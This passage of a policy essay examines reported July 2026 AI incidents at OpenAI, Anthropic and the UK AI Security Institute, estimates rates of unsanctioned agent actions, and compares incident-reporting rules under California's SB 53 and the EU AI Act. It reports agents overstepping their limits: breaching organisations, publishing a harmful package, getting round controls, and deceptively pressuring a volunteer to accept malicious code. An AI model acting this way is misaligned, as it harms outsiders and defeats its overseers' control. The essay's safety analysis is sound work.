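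OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the incident. If so, OpenAI monitored its customers' use of AI more closely than its own tests of a highly capable unreleased model.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests with faulty settings. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April, and that one model had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

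The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI had run hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, and according to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff then found that agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, using false identities to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

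AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, told the people and organisations affected, and is adding stricter internet controls and live monitoring. To see what the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the agents had not broken out of anything. It had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

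In both the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, an agent got past the point where its operators expected it to stop, and they found out afterwards. It was mostly an alert volunteer who limited the harm at AISI. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would stop a more capable agent.

### What 10 runs in 122 can show

Ten runs out of 122 is 8%. If the runs were independent, the usual calculation would put the true rate somewhere between about 4% and 15%. But this average combines very different results:

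| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 in all 122 runs, it would probably have found more than ten with unsanctioned actions. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs, but this is weak evidence, because by the rule of three, 44 runs without an event are consistent with an average rate of up to 7%.

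The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so treating them as 19 separate events would exaggerate the evidence. A repeat of the same test could easily give a rate outside the calculated range.

The count shows only that Mythos 5, with internet access, no cyber safeguards and a very hard task, took unsanctioned action often enough for testers to expect it again. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by permitted means, though agents also took unsanctioned action in some correctly configured runs. The 21% figure does not apply to a customer asking the public version of a model to edit a spreadsheet, and multiplying it by the number of AI users would be meaningless.

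The count is even weaker evidence of the chance that such an action would escalate. None of the ten runs caused known harm. Even if they were independent, the true chance of harm could be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten runs would all end harmlessly about 5% of the time (0.74^10). "Harm" here could mean one infected computer, which is far from a catastrophe.

To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, an analyst would have to do what the NRC did for Duane Arnold and work out what else had to fail. Suppose three more barriers stood between the rejected code and a disaster, such as the volunteer's review, other programmers' checks and the defences of whoever installed the software. If each had somewhere between a 1% and a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all three would fail is between 1 in a million and 1 in 8, a range that spans a factor of 125,000. The NRC's likely range for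 the storm was much narrower, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, which is a factor of 20.

Companies could narrow that range by testing the barriers directly. With permission, a company could send harmless imitations of malicious code to 300 software projects and count how many reviewers approve them. The result would apply only if the imitations were as persuasive as the agent's code, but it would replace one guess with a measurement. Until then, companies can learn from an incident like AISI's which barriers failed and which one held, which is enough to decide what to repair.

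### Which incidents companies must report

California and the European Union both require AI companies to report serious incidents, but mostly after somebody has been harmed. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a frontier model's weights, or other unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines by its severity;
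- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can cover a near miss, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

In the EU, the AI Act's duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. It sets no fixed deadline for these models, but the code of practice does for companies that sign it:

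| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death |
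| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Not by themselves, but a report on a serious incident should include any related pattern of near misses |

A separate article of the EU Act will require similar reports about AI systems in high-risk uses, such as medical devices, to national regulators.

The incidents of July 2026 fit these rules poorly. None is known to have led to death or injury. OpenAI's agents got round its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived the company and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the EU code, a break-in at another company could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the model mainly responsible was an internal one OpenAI had never sold. AISI's most serious case falls outside SB 53's deception clause because the agent tried to deceive a volunteer, not its developer.

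SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A company could describe a near miss in one of these summaries, but it would largely decide for itself what to include.

The NRC requires reports at a much earlier stage. A reactor owner must report a fault that could have prevented a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system at the time. Owners filed 165 reports in 2024. NRC staff set aside 85% of them after a first look and analysed 24. A similar rule for AI might require a report whenever an agent reaches a computer outside the limits of its task, or when monitoring fails to detect this. The rule would have to exclude ordinary exploration, because agents often check what they can access in a test environment, and a regulator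 would receive too many reports to handle.

Companies may also look less hard for incidents that they would have to report. American aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Confidential reports could spare AI companies headlines like those about OpenAI and Anthropic in July. But other companies would learn from the reports only if the regulator passed the lessons on, as the NRC did after the storm in Iowa.
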